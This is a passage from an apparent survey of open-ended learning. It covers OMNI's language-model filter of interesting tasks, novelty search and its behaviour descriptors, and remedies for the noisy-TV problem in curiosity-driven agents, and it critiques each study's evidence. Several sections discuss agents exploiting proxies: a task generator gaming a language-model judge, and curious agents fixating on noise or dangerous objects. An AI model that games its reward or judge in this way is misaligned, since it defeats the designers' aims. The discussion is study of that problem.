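The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, a model that wasn't penalized for forgetting could collect reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning. That danger is smaller here because the agent is rewarded for completing tasks, not for the progress the curriculum records.

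### How the language model filters tasks

The second test works on the list of tasks:

1. The program gives the language model a description of the environment, the tasks that the agent already does well and a set of candidate tasks. It also states the aim, which is to learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible.
2. The model labels each candidate as interesting or boring, guided by a few worked examples in the prompt.
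3. The program multiplies the learning-progress weight of each boring task by 0.001.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of practising each task.

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that differed from these only in a number, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks designed to be impossible for the agent.

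If the 105 possible tasks all showed equal progress, a curriculum based on progress alone would spend about 86% of its practice on the 90 boring ones. With perfect labels, the filter would reduce that to 0.6% by giving each boring task a weight of 0.001. But if there were 15,000 equally learnable boring tasks, they would take up half of the practice even with the filter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used a different design for settings with unlimited possible tasks. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, they gave the language model the tasks that the agent could and could not yet do. The model suggested new tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The learning-progress rule then chose among the tasks collected so far.

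### What the OMNI experiments found

The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone, in ten runs per method. The third environment was BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows up to five instructions in sequence, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The language model was GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in the other two environments. The table shows the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate was at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

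| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring Crafter tasks than the curriculum that spent more time on them. An agent that has learned to collect wood well can probably collect three pieces with little extra practice, so time spent on such variants was largely wasted.

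The language model did about as well as an "oracle" filter that used the correct labels. It also handled boring tasks that were combinations of interesting ones, or synonyms such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". These are good results for a model with no special training for the job. But the researchers designed the boring tasks to be recognisably boring, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could spot repeats that people would find obvious. It does not test cases where people would disagree, or where a dull task later proves useful.

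The results in the other environments are harder to interpret. In BabyAI, even OMNI's average success rate was below 1%, because most of the tasks were too difficult. In the kitchen, the other two methods used randomly generated tasks that could require up to ten steps in order, while GPT-4 suggested tasks suited to the agent's ability. The program also tested each method only on tasks it had already tried. Much of the gap between 13 and 2 may therefore reflect easier tasks, not more interesting ones. A fairer test would have included a model that suggested easy but dull tasks.

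OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor by a group that again included Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, extends the kitchen design by having the language model write code for the whole simulated environment as well as the reward. It could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. This removes a limit set by the designers, but it also makes the outcome depend more on which tasks the model rates as interesting.

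### A judge of interest is also a proxy

A language model's judgment of what is interesting is a proxy for human interest, just as a novelty score is a proxy for stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that "any model will have pathologies uncovered once it is a target metric". They give the example of a task generator trained to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, which might eventually make the judge's ratings worthless. Language models already learn to exploit judges in other kinds of training.

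Their experiments did little to test whether the judge could be gamed. The agent earned its reward by completing tasks and could not influence the judge's verdicts. In Crafter, the judge assessed a fixed list that nobody had optimised to get a favourable verdict.

Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of trivial tasks. In a list of 90 trivial tasks, about one gets through, which does no harm. Among a million trivial variants, 10,000 would get through, and a generator trained on the judge's approval would learn to produce tasks like these. The judge would be as accurate as before on an ordinary sample of tasks, but most of the tasks it approved could be trivial.

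As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest training the judge on human ratings of its choices and repeating this as often as necessary, much as developers train language models on human preferences. This should correct errors that people notice, but people can rate only a small share of what a fast generator produces.

Critics can also object that a judge trained on existing text may favour the familiar. A model can easily tell whether skills such as cooking and cutting wood matter because people have written a great deal about them, but it has no such text about a stepping stone that nobody has seen. If the judge prefers whatever resembles things people already value, it may repeat the mistake that Lehman and Stanley found in ordinary goals and reject the flatworm because it does not look like anything important. The OMNI experiments cannot settle this, because all their tasks came from familiar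 activities.

Zhang and colleagues reply in effect that people have never been interested only in the familiar. People can sense that something has potential before they know where it leads, and a model trained on their writing may have picked up some of that ability. The best evidence that people have this ability is Picbreeder, where users needed only 74 generations to evolve a skull that automated searches of 30,000 generations failed to reproduce. But those users were judging pictures by their own taste, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would have picked the same ancestors.

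The judge can also be useful without recognising what is new to humanity, because it compares each task with what the agent can already do. Almost everything people know is new to an agent that has just learned to pick up a knife. A preference for familiar tasks would matter more once the agent had learned most of what people can teach it.

A judge could also correct a weakness of learning progress as a measure. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that handles other kitchen objects well but has never managed to peel an egg. A rule based on progress would drop the task because the success rate stays at zero. A language model that knows what else the agent can do might conclude that the agent only needs more attempts. Their preliminary tests suggest language models can make this kind of judgement. However, a judge that can overlook a lack of progress could also keep an agent working on something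 it will never learn.

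## Does novelty search fail when behaviour is described in many dimensions?

In experiments with simulated robots, novelty search did not consistently get worse as the behaviour descriptor got longer, as it should if irrelevant numbers mask the useful ones. In some tasks, descriptors with 100 or even 400 numbers did no measurable harm. In others, the search slowed down or kept finding new behaviours that were no use for the task. One of the worst failures came from a descriptor with only two numbers.

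### The maze without an outer wall

Lehman and Stanley reported that failure themselves, after removing two walls from the edge of their hard maze so that robots could leave it and travel outside without a boundary. In 100 runs of each method, novelty search solved the maze 5 times and selection for closeness to the goal solved it twice, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the closed maze, novelty search had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs.

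The likely reason is that robots could keep earning novelty outside the maze, so the archive filled with stopping points in empty space, which don't help the population evolve to navigate corridors. The success counts fit this explanation but don't show where the robots went.

The result supports the view that novelty is a proxy like any other, since robots could score well on it without getting closer to a useful skill. It weakens Lehman and Stanley's position less than it appears to, because their argument already required limits on behaviour. The goal-based search did no better, so switching to it would not have helped.

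Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez reached a similar conclusion in 2011 with a task that had far more possible outcomes than a closed maze. Selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for the task. As *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* explains, their remedy was to rescale both scores to lie between 0 and 1 within the population and add them:

$$\text{score}(x) = (1-\rho)\,\text{fit}(x) + \rho\,\text{nov}(x)$$

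Here fit is the task score, nov is the novelty score, and the experimenter chooses the weight $\rho$, much as $\beta$ sets the weight of a curiosity reward. On a deceptive box-pushing task, the combined score outperformed either score alone.

### Long descriptors that did no harm

The usual worry is that distances between long descriptors become uninformative. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, point out that for many kinds of data the nearest and furthest neighbours end up almost equally far away as dimensions are added. If the numbers in a descriptor are independent and uniformly random, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two behaviours is about 84% of its average with two numbers, 12% with 100 and 6% with 400, by which point a novelty score can distinguish little between behaviours.

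Lehman and Stanley tested this in the closed hard maze. They recorded a robot's position at regular intervals, up to 200 times per run, instead of only where it stopped. This gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed over 40 runs. They attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) offer another explanation in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. A robot cannot jump across the maze, so its position at one moment largely determines where it can be next, and 400 numbers may carry little more information than a handful. They compared a descriptor containing only the final position with one containing eight positions, 50 time steps apart, in 70 runs per maze. They also measured how strongly the final position correlated with the seven earlier ones.

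The correlation was high in the hard maze, where the two descriptors did equally well, and lower in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, where the longer descriptor slowed the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson used NEAT in both mazes, so starting with small networks cannot be enough to keep a long descriptor from slowing the search.

A third maze, shaped like a star, did not fit the pattern. Its average correlation was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, so the shorter descriptor should have been faster again, but it was much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the maze's many narrow corridors were the cause. Robots that took quite different routes got stuck in the same corridor and ended at nearly the same point, so the route may have held information about a robot's potential that the final position lacked. They did not confirm this explanation, but the result shows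 that a longer descriptor can sometimes help.

The swarm study also found that extra dimensions did no harm, in a different task. Seven robots scattered over a three-metre by three-metre arena had to gather in one group. One descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group every five seconds, giving 50 numbers. Another recorded the number of separate clusters at the same times, and a third combined the two into 100 numbers. Over 30 runs, the combined descriptor did slightly better than either of the others, and about as well as selecting directly for performance on the task.

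The researchers also attribute this to correlation. The robots' speed limits how much the average distance can change in five seconds, and a scattered swarm must have many clusters. The search could therefore reach only a small part of the 100-dimensional space. In the invented example with 100 irrelevant numbers, by contrast, every number was independent of the others.

### When the extra numbers are free to vary

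Kistemaker and Whiteson built a task in which the extra numbers really were independent. Each genome consisted of four points on a 100 by 100 grid. All the points started in one corner, and a mutation could move each coordinate by up to three cells. The goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three points did not affect success. They used a simple evolutionary algorithm instead of NEAT, so the search had no mechanism for ordering behaviours from simple to complex.

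With all four points in the descriptor, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations. With three points, 21 runs failed. With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. Irrelevant numbers therefore made the search much slower, often too slow to finish, although 41 of the four-point runs still succeeded in a space of $10^{16}$ possible behaviours. The goal's position probably helped, because it was the furthest cell from the start and a search that rewards distance from earlier behaviours tends to push outwards.

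They then made the descriptor smaller by treating some cells as identical. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point above that line has the same chance of leading to the goal as its mirror image below. Folding the grid along this diagonal cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding it along the other diagonal gave a descriptor of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal. That fold treats the start and the goal as the same cell, so the goal counts as familiar from the first generation.

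Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a descriptor should merge genomes whose descendants have similar prospects. They define these prospects as

$$D_K(x,f) = \sum_{y\,:\,F(y)=f} P_K(x,y)$$

where $P_K(x,y)$ is the probability that genome $x$ has turned into genome $y$ after $K$ generations of mutation, and $F(y)$ is the task score of $y$. So $D_K(x,f)$ is the chance that a descendant of $x$ will score $f$. If two genomes have the same chances for every $f$ and $K$, exploring both is a waste of effort. If their chances differ a lot, merging them can hide the way to the goal.

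No designer could calculate this for a real problem, because it requires the scores of all genomes, and anyone who had those would not need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the original problem. That seems too pessimistic for mazes, where final position was an obvious choice and mostly a good one. But in their star maze an obvious choice was a bad one, and they could not explain with confidence why.

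### Two extra numbers in a robot swarm

Even a short descriptor can do harm. In the swarm study's harder task, five robots shared a charging station. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 to 10 units a second, so without charging it would stop after 100 to 200 seconds of a 250-second run.

The short descriptor had two numbers, the count of surviving robots and their average energy. The longer one added their average speed and average distance from the station. Each version ran 30 times for 400 generations.

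With the short descriptor, novelty search consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. Selecting for the task itself was less reliable, coming close to the maximum score in 10 runs but failing in another 10 to evolve any controller that consistently kept even one robot alive. With the longer descriptor, novelty search scored significantly lower than with the short one. It tried many combinations of speed, distance and energy, but in almost all of them at most one robot was still alive at the end. The region where the whole swarm often survived was among the least explored.

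This is the clearest case of useless variety in a bounded space. The added numbers were not random, but they were easier to change than the number of survivors, since a controller can make robots slower or keep them further from the station while they all run out of energy. The search was still improving when the runs ended, so it might have succeeded with more generations.

The short descriptor also had an advantage because it measured almost the same two quantities as the task score, which consisted of the number of survivors and the robots' average energy. A search for new values of these quantities was almost certain to try behaviours with more survivors. So this comparison doesn't show that novelty search finds solutions without guidance, because the designers had put guidance into the descriptor.

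Leaving speed out of the descriptor also made novelty search find one successful strategy less often, because the short descriptor did not distinguish slow robots from fast ones. In this strategy, a robot charged, moved a short distance away and stayed almost still to save energy until it needed to charge again.

The researchers tried adding the task score back in two ways, using either a minimum score that rose during the run or Cuccu and Gomez's weighted sum, with three-quarters of the weight on novelty. Each did significantly better than novelty alone when the descriptor had four numbers, and about as well when it had two. Both shifted search time from swarms that died to swarms that survived, without narrowing the range of behaviours found.

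### An archive that forgets

Searching a large space for a long time also makes the archive slow to use, because the computer has to compare each new behaviour with the stored ones. Researchers usually limit the archive's size, but then the record of where the search has been may be incomplete.

Suppose robots move along a corridor, the archive holds only the three latest stopping points, and novelty is the distance to the nearest one. Robots have stopped at 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the archive contains 20, 30 and 40. A robot that stops at 50 gets a novelty score of 10, and so does a robot that goes back to position 10. Researchers call repeated returns of this kind *cycling*.

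In the closed maze, limiting the archive to 250 entries did no harm. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the population may no longer be able to return to places dropped from the archive.

Salehi and colleagues looked for cycling in a larger space. A simulated four-legged "ant" had to visit three areas of a maze, and the descriptor recorded its position at 16 points along its path, which makes 32 numbers. To detect cycling, they took the population $P_i$ of an earlier generation $i$ and asked how novel it would appear in a later generation $j$:

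$$Q(i,j) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{x \in P_i} \Omega^{j}(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the population size and $\Omega^j$ is the novelty score as it would be calculated at generation $j$. If the search keeps a good record of past behaviours, $Q(i,j)$ falls as $j$ increases and stays low. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, it fell at first and then rose again, in one example above its original value. Larger archives reduced the effect.

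Their alternative needs no archive. It applies random network distillation to descriptors, so the copying error on a behaviour's descriptor is its novelty score. The method trains the copying network on each generation's behaviours and then discards those behaviours, so the computation needed does not grow with the length of the search. In the ant maze, earlier behaviours were less likely to become novel again than with any of the archives, and calculating novelty took about a quarter as long as with the largest archive.

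It is much less clear that cycling made the search worse. Every method found a solution within the first hundred generations. With ten new archive entries per generation, even the smallest archive would not have filled up until about generation 200, so those early solutions are not evidence of how forgetting affects the search. All the methods covered a similar, tiny share of the possible paths, and the largest archive covered slightly more than the archive-free method. Each experiment ran only three times, and the ant also received a reward for each area it reached. In the simpler closed maze, over 20 runs, the archive-free method was a little slower to cover the whole space.

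Returning to an old region can be useful. Some places can only be reached through a rare mutation, and a population may have to come back to the same starting point many times before that mutation happens. Returning is harmful when the population goes back because the novelty score no longer counts the region as visited, and doing so doesn't expand what the population can reach.

A novelty score without an archive would probably still reward erratic behaviour. A network trained to recognise familiar descriptors should give a random list of 32 numbers a high novelty score almost every time, for the same reason that RND keeps giving high scores to a screen of static.

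### Lucky runs

Erratic behaviour matters most when a single trial decides whether a controller counts as novel. If the archive admits every behaviour whose novelty exceeds a threshold, a controller that reaches a new place by luck gets a permanent entry and may also become a parent. That entry lowers the novelty score of any later controller that reaches the same place reliably.

One such entry makes little difference. Suppose a new area is 12 units from every earlier behaviour and novelty is the average distance to 15 neighbours. The first robot to arrive scores 12. After one lucky entry, a reliable robot that stops at the same point scores 11.2. After eight such entries, it has eight neighbours at distance 0 and seven at distance 12, so it scores 5.6. That is below the usual starting threshold of 6, so the search treats the area as known even though no controller has learned how to get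 there.

An adaptive threshold for entering the archive could make this worse. Kistemaker and Whiteson's threshold rises whenever too many behaviours enter in a given period. If erratic controllers keep producing behaviours that look new, the threshold rises for every controller, including a reliable one that gets slightly further than its parents.

The swarm study instead added individuals to its archive at random, each with a 2% chance, or about four per generation in a population of 200. A lucky trial could still help a controller reproduce, but it did not directly improve the controller's chance of entering the archive.

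The researchers also ran every controller ten times from different random starting positions and averaged the ten descriptors. If a robot stops at a random point in a corridor 100 units long, its final position has a standard deviation of about 29 units in a single trial, but the average of ten trials has a standard deviation of only about 9. Most erratic robots will therefore appear to stop near the middle, and they no longer look new once the archive contains a few of them.

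Averaging over trials can hide differences in behaviour. A robot that always stops at 50 and a robot that goes to one end or the other at random can receive the same descriptor, even though the second robot never stops at 50. Averaging also multiplies the number of simulations. With 200 controllers, 250 generations and ten trials per controller, one run of the gathering task took 500,000 simulations.

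Luck also affects the final result, because the experimenter usually reports the best controller. If 200 controllers are equally good and their scores vary normally between trials, the one with the highest score after one trial each will appear about 2.7 standard deviations better than it is. Averaging ten trials each reduces this to about 0.9. The swarm researchers reduced this error by running the best controller of each generation another 100 times. In the gathering task, they also combined the ten task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives unreliable controllers lower scores. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.5.

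These precautions are sensible, but the study did not compare ten trials with one, so it does not show how much harm lucky runs do or whether selecting for novelty makes controllers more erratic over the generations.

### Descriptors that nobody writes by hand

Researchers have tried to choose descriptors without relying on the designer's intuition. One option, which works for any robot, is to record everything the robot senses and does. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, the resulting spaces are usually very large and hard to interpret, and they have no direct connection to the task.

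The same paper proposes a compromise. The experimenter writes a formal description of the robots and objects in the task, and a program derives the descriptor from it. The program measures, for example, how far apart the robots are and how far each group is from each object, and stores the average and final value of each measurement. It then rescales the values so that measurements with a wide range don't dominate the others. In three tasks with groups of robots, these descriptors performed about as well as ones designed by people. But the search also selected for the task score, so the result doesn't show that novelty alone works with such descriptors.

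A computer can also learn the descriptor from the robot's observations during the search. On three tasks with rare rewards, a method of this type matched existing methods and needed much less prior information about the task. However, the learned numbers may not be the relevant ones. For instance, a network that learns to compress camera images may use more of its descriptor for a large moving shadow than for the small block the robot has to push.

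The evidence on long descriptors is still limited, partly because researchers have avoided them. Salehi and colleagues noted in 2021 that most descriptors had fewer than eight numbers. The direct comparisons of short and long descriptors date from 2011 and 2013 and used small networks in simulated mazes and robot swarms. They give designers reason to worry less about a descriptor's length than about whether it includes something easy to vary but useless for the task.

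## Does random noise trap curious agents in practice?

Random noise can trap a curious agent when researchers build the noise into its environment, but they have had more trouble finding such traps in ordinary video games. The largest early test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

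### Curiosity without a score

In most of the Atari games, the agents' scores rose during training, although the agents never received them. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. As gaps open, the pattern of bricks becomes less familiar and harder to predict, so an agent that maximises prediction error keeps hitting bricks and collects points as a by-product.

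In Super Mario Bros., when the researchers raised the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, an agent driven only by curiosity discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

The study's explanation is that game designers introduce new things in a sensible order and reward players for continuing, so novelty and score tend to go together. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey they did not, and curious agents could do worse than an agent that acted at random. Prediction error was a good proxy for the score in many of these games because of how people designed them, so these results give little reason to expect the same in a warehouse or a forest.

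The researchers did not observe the noisy-TV problem in any of the games. One likely reason is that these games contain little that resembles static.

### A television in the maze

The researchers had to create the problem themselves to test it. They used a maze of nine rooms in which the agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for getting there. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

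The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the agent measured its prediction error on random features or on learned ones. But some agents consistently reached the goal when training went on for long enough.

The television delayed the agents but did not trap all of them permanently. Their task reward probably helped. Once an agent has found the goal by chance, the reward for returning there competes with the reward for changing channels, and the outcome depends on the weight $\beta$. A purely curious agent would have had no task reward to draw it away from the television. The evidence is also limited, because *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* averages only three runs per curve unless otherwise noted.

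### Agents caught without a television

Two other cases from 2018 involved no screen of static. In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agents of Burda and colleagues collected the rewards they knew how to get, then kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggested that such moments are rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the copying network's error on them stays high.

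*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a three-dimensional maze that could fire a gun. It was rewarded for prediction error, and it kept firing at the walls instead of exploring. The effect of a shot follows the rules of the simulation, but the agent's model could not predict it well.

Neither agent's behavior depended on true randomness. The agent with the skull had too few examples to learn from, and the agent at the wall had a model too weak for what it had to predict. A fix that removes only irreducible noise might therefore miss both problems. The skull's reward should fade as the agent gathers more examples, but the agent can waste a lot of training before then.

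### Three repairs and what they assume

**Learned features.** Measuring prediction error on a compressed description of the screen can leave the noise out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* says such a description should be compact, contain everything important and stay stable during training. None of the options it compared is certain to have all three properties. Raw pixels are stable and contain everything important, but they are far from compact, and agents that used them did badly in every environment.

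A fixed random network gives stable features, but they may leave out something important. These features worked surprisingly well in the games, but less well when conditions changed. Training on the first level of Super Mario Bros. did not help agents with random features on a later level with night-time colours, but it did help agents with learned features.

The learned features were inverse dynamics features, as in ICM, and training does not push the network to represent a television that the agent cannot affect. The fix therefore depends on the agent not controlling the noise. If an action changes the channel, the network can identify that action only from the change on the screen, so the features include the noise again. The features can also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, such as an approaching enemy.

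In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed ensemble disagreement, which trains several world models at once and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. For the coin pixel, all the models should eventually predict 0.5, so their predictions match even though each is wrong about every frame.

This takes time, because models that have seen only a few frames disagree about noise too. Suppose that each model has seen its own $n$ frames and predicts their average. The variance of the models' guesses is then about

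$$\frac{0.25}{n}$$

which is 0.025 after 10 frames and 0.0025 after 100. If this variance is the reward, the coin pixel pays about 1.3 in total over the first hundred frames, compared with 25 for plain prediction error.

A full screen of static is harder to ignore. With 84 by 84 random pixels, the total variance is about $1764/n$ after each model has seen $n$ frames. A new enemy that covers 8 by 8 pixels adds a variance of at most 16, so the static gives a larger reward until each model has seen about 110 frames. The method assumes that the agent has time for this period and enough computing power for several models.

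**Subtracting the noise.** A network can estimate how much of its error is noise, and the agent can receive only the rest. As Hou and colleagues summarise a method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed in 2022, the reward is

$$r_t^{i} = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\Sigma(s_t,a_t)$$

where $f$ predicts the next state, $\Sigma$ is the estimated variance of the noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. For the coin pixel, with a correct estimate of 0.25 and $\lambda = 1$, the reward is zero. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it is 0.05 on every frame, and the agent can go on collecting it.

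The repair assumes that the network can distinguish noise from what the agent has not yet learned, which is the problem the repair was meant to solve. If the network misclassifies a complicated but learnable mechanism as noise, the reward for studying it disappears before the agent has learned how it works.

### Progress on a logarithmic scale

In 2025, Hou and colleagues went back to rewarding progress. Like Schmidhuber in 1991, they use a second network that learns how large an error to expect. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the world model at regular intervals and pays the agent

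$$r_t^{i} = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error on the observation that follows $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. The second network, $g$, predicts the logarithm of the error that the model would have made before its last update.

As with other rewards for progress, the agent gets no reward from the coin pixel once the model has settled on 0.5. If an update halves the error in a corridor from 0.04 to 0.02, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

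Because of the logarithm, halving an error from 0.0004 to 0.0002 also gives a reward of 0.69, although the model has barely anything left to learn. If every update halved the error, the reward would never shrink. Real networks do not improve this smoothly, and in the paper's own tests the reward for a learnable image did fall to zero, but the formula does not guarantee this.

Hou and colleagues also prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the *information gain*, a measure of how much new data updates the model. Under their assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. But they do not prove an upper limit, so the reward could be much larger than the information gain. Mittal and Gupta's bound for a sealed test does limit how much an agent can overstate its progress.

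### Mazes, cars and random photographs

The first test used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random digits, so an agent would have favoured them. A third method, EDT, rewards states that are far in time from those already visited. It kept giving a higher reward for the random digits.

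The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the "do nothing" action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. EDT visited the most without noise, with 1,276.

Across the maze experiments, Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,347.6 places, about 7.6% more than the next best method. The next best method can have visited at most 1,276 places without noise. If the overall average gives the three versions equal weight, that method must have averaged at least 1,240 in the two noisy versions, so it lost very little. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all the rival methods got significantly worse with noise.

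The third test, which gave a clearer result, used the Mountain Car problem, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues replaced the usual reward with three reward points at random locations, divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins, and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers between −1 and 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

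| Method | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME, a bonus for states unlike earlier ones in the episode | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
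| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Prediction error on inverse dynamics features went from one of the best methods to the worst. This fits the weakness of those features, because the agent's own action produced the noise.

The relative drop makes Learning Progress Monitoring look better than it is. Without noise, four of the six rivals explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring, so they had more to lose. With noise, it led ensemble disagreement by six percentage points, but its own results varied by 14.6 points between runs, so five runs are too few to establish that it is better.

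The car also stands still while the agent uses the noisy control, so an agent that set the control at random would lose many of its steps even without any attraction to noise. The comparison doesn't include such an agent, so it can't separate time lost by accident from time spent seeking noise.

Hou and colleagues ran a similar test in three Atari games, adding two idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. The score of Learning Progress Monitoring fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME was the best method in the ordinary version of Space Invaders but lost its entire score when the researchers added these actions.

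### Paying for the error that can still disappear

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) instead define the ideal reward as how much each update reduces the model's total error over every transition the agent has seen so far. Computing it would mean testing the model on the whole history at every step.

If later rewards count as much as early ones, the errors at intermediate stages cancel when we add up these rewards over a training run. Each transition then contributes its error when the agent visited it minus its error at the end of training. The agent can therefore receive that difference immediately if something can predict the final error.

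A second network, the *critic*, makes this prediction. It learns from the error that remains just after each update, and the reward is

$$r_t = e(s_t,a_t \mid \theta_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

where $e$ is the current model's error and $\phi$ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. A random transition should soon pay about zero. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent goes back there and provides more examples, which correct the estimate.

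Learning Progress Monitoring rewards improvement that has already happened, while the critic rewards error that training could still remove. The agent can therefore receive a high reward from the critic for something it has only just encountered. As with progress rewards, the agent will stop seeking out patterns that aren't random but are too hard for its model to learn.

The test environment was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, the patterns were fixed. In the other, each pixel was randomly black or white on every visit. The agent started in the random half, next to the border, and moved for 35,000 steps. The researchers measured how well its world model predicted the patterns in the fixed half, in five runs per method.

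| Reward | Final error in the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Critic with advance knowledge of the noise | 1.74 |
| Learned critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the cell's coordinates | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The agent with a prediction-error reward showed the noisy-TV problem. It stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. Its model's error was no lower than that of a model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel, which is $0.5\sqrt{200}$, or about 7.07, so it had learned practically nothing about the learnable half.

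Four of the five older rewards ended worse than random movement, including one-step improvement, a reward that random pixels can keep producing. RND did slightly better than random movement when it received the cell's coordinates, which contain no noise, but almost as badly as prediction error when it received the pixels. Whether RND falls into the trap can therefore depend on which input the designer chooses.

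The poor result for visit counts is puzzling because the agent counted visits to cells, and noisy pixels cannot make a familiar cell look new. Bhaskara and Wang note that counting spreads visits without regard to what the agent can learn, but random movement does the same and ended with less than half the error. Something other than noise may have caused the failure.

The learned critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. Over the last 5,000 steps, its agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement and 95.3% for an agent whose critic was given the true noise level.

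Random movement was a strong competitor because the grid has no walls, so an agent moving at random wanders into the learnable half anyway. Random movement would probably have done much worse in a maze with long corridors, and some of the older rewards might have beaten it there. Bhaskara and Wang did not test ensembles, and they acknowledge testing the critic only on this small grid.

### Learning which futures belong together

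Contrastive methods train a network to place matching items close together and others far apart. In the versions tested on noise, the matching items are the agent's current situation and a state it reaches soon afterwards.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, turn this into a curiosity reward:

$$r = \lVert \phi(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_f)\rVert$$

The network represents the current state and action as $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ and a later state $s_f$ from the same run as $\psi(s_f)$. The reward is high when the current state and action give little information about later states.

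The training task discourages the agent from watching static. The network has to pick out which of many later states goes with a given current state. Pixels that change at random in every frame don't help with this, so the features should leave them out.

This assumes that the noise has no lasting effect. Suppose a remote control switches a television to a random channel, which then stays on. The channel is now useful to the network because it helps match each moment with later ones, but which channel comes on remains unpredictable. Such a television might still attract the agent.

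Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent covered every cell. They did not run any other method there, so the result doesn't show whether this noise would have trapped an ordinary curious agent. In noise-free tests on simulated robots, the method found more states than RND. A humanoid robot in a U-shaped maze learned to jump over the wall, which Mohamed and colleagues count as a success.

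They also regard it as an advantage that the reward does not fall to zero once the agent has explored everything. But an agent can normally return to its task because the reward fades, and they leave combining their reward with a task reward to future work.

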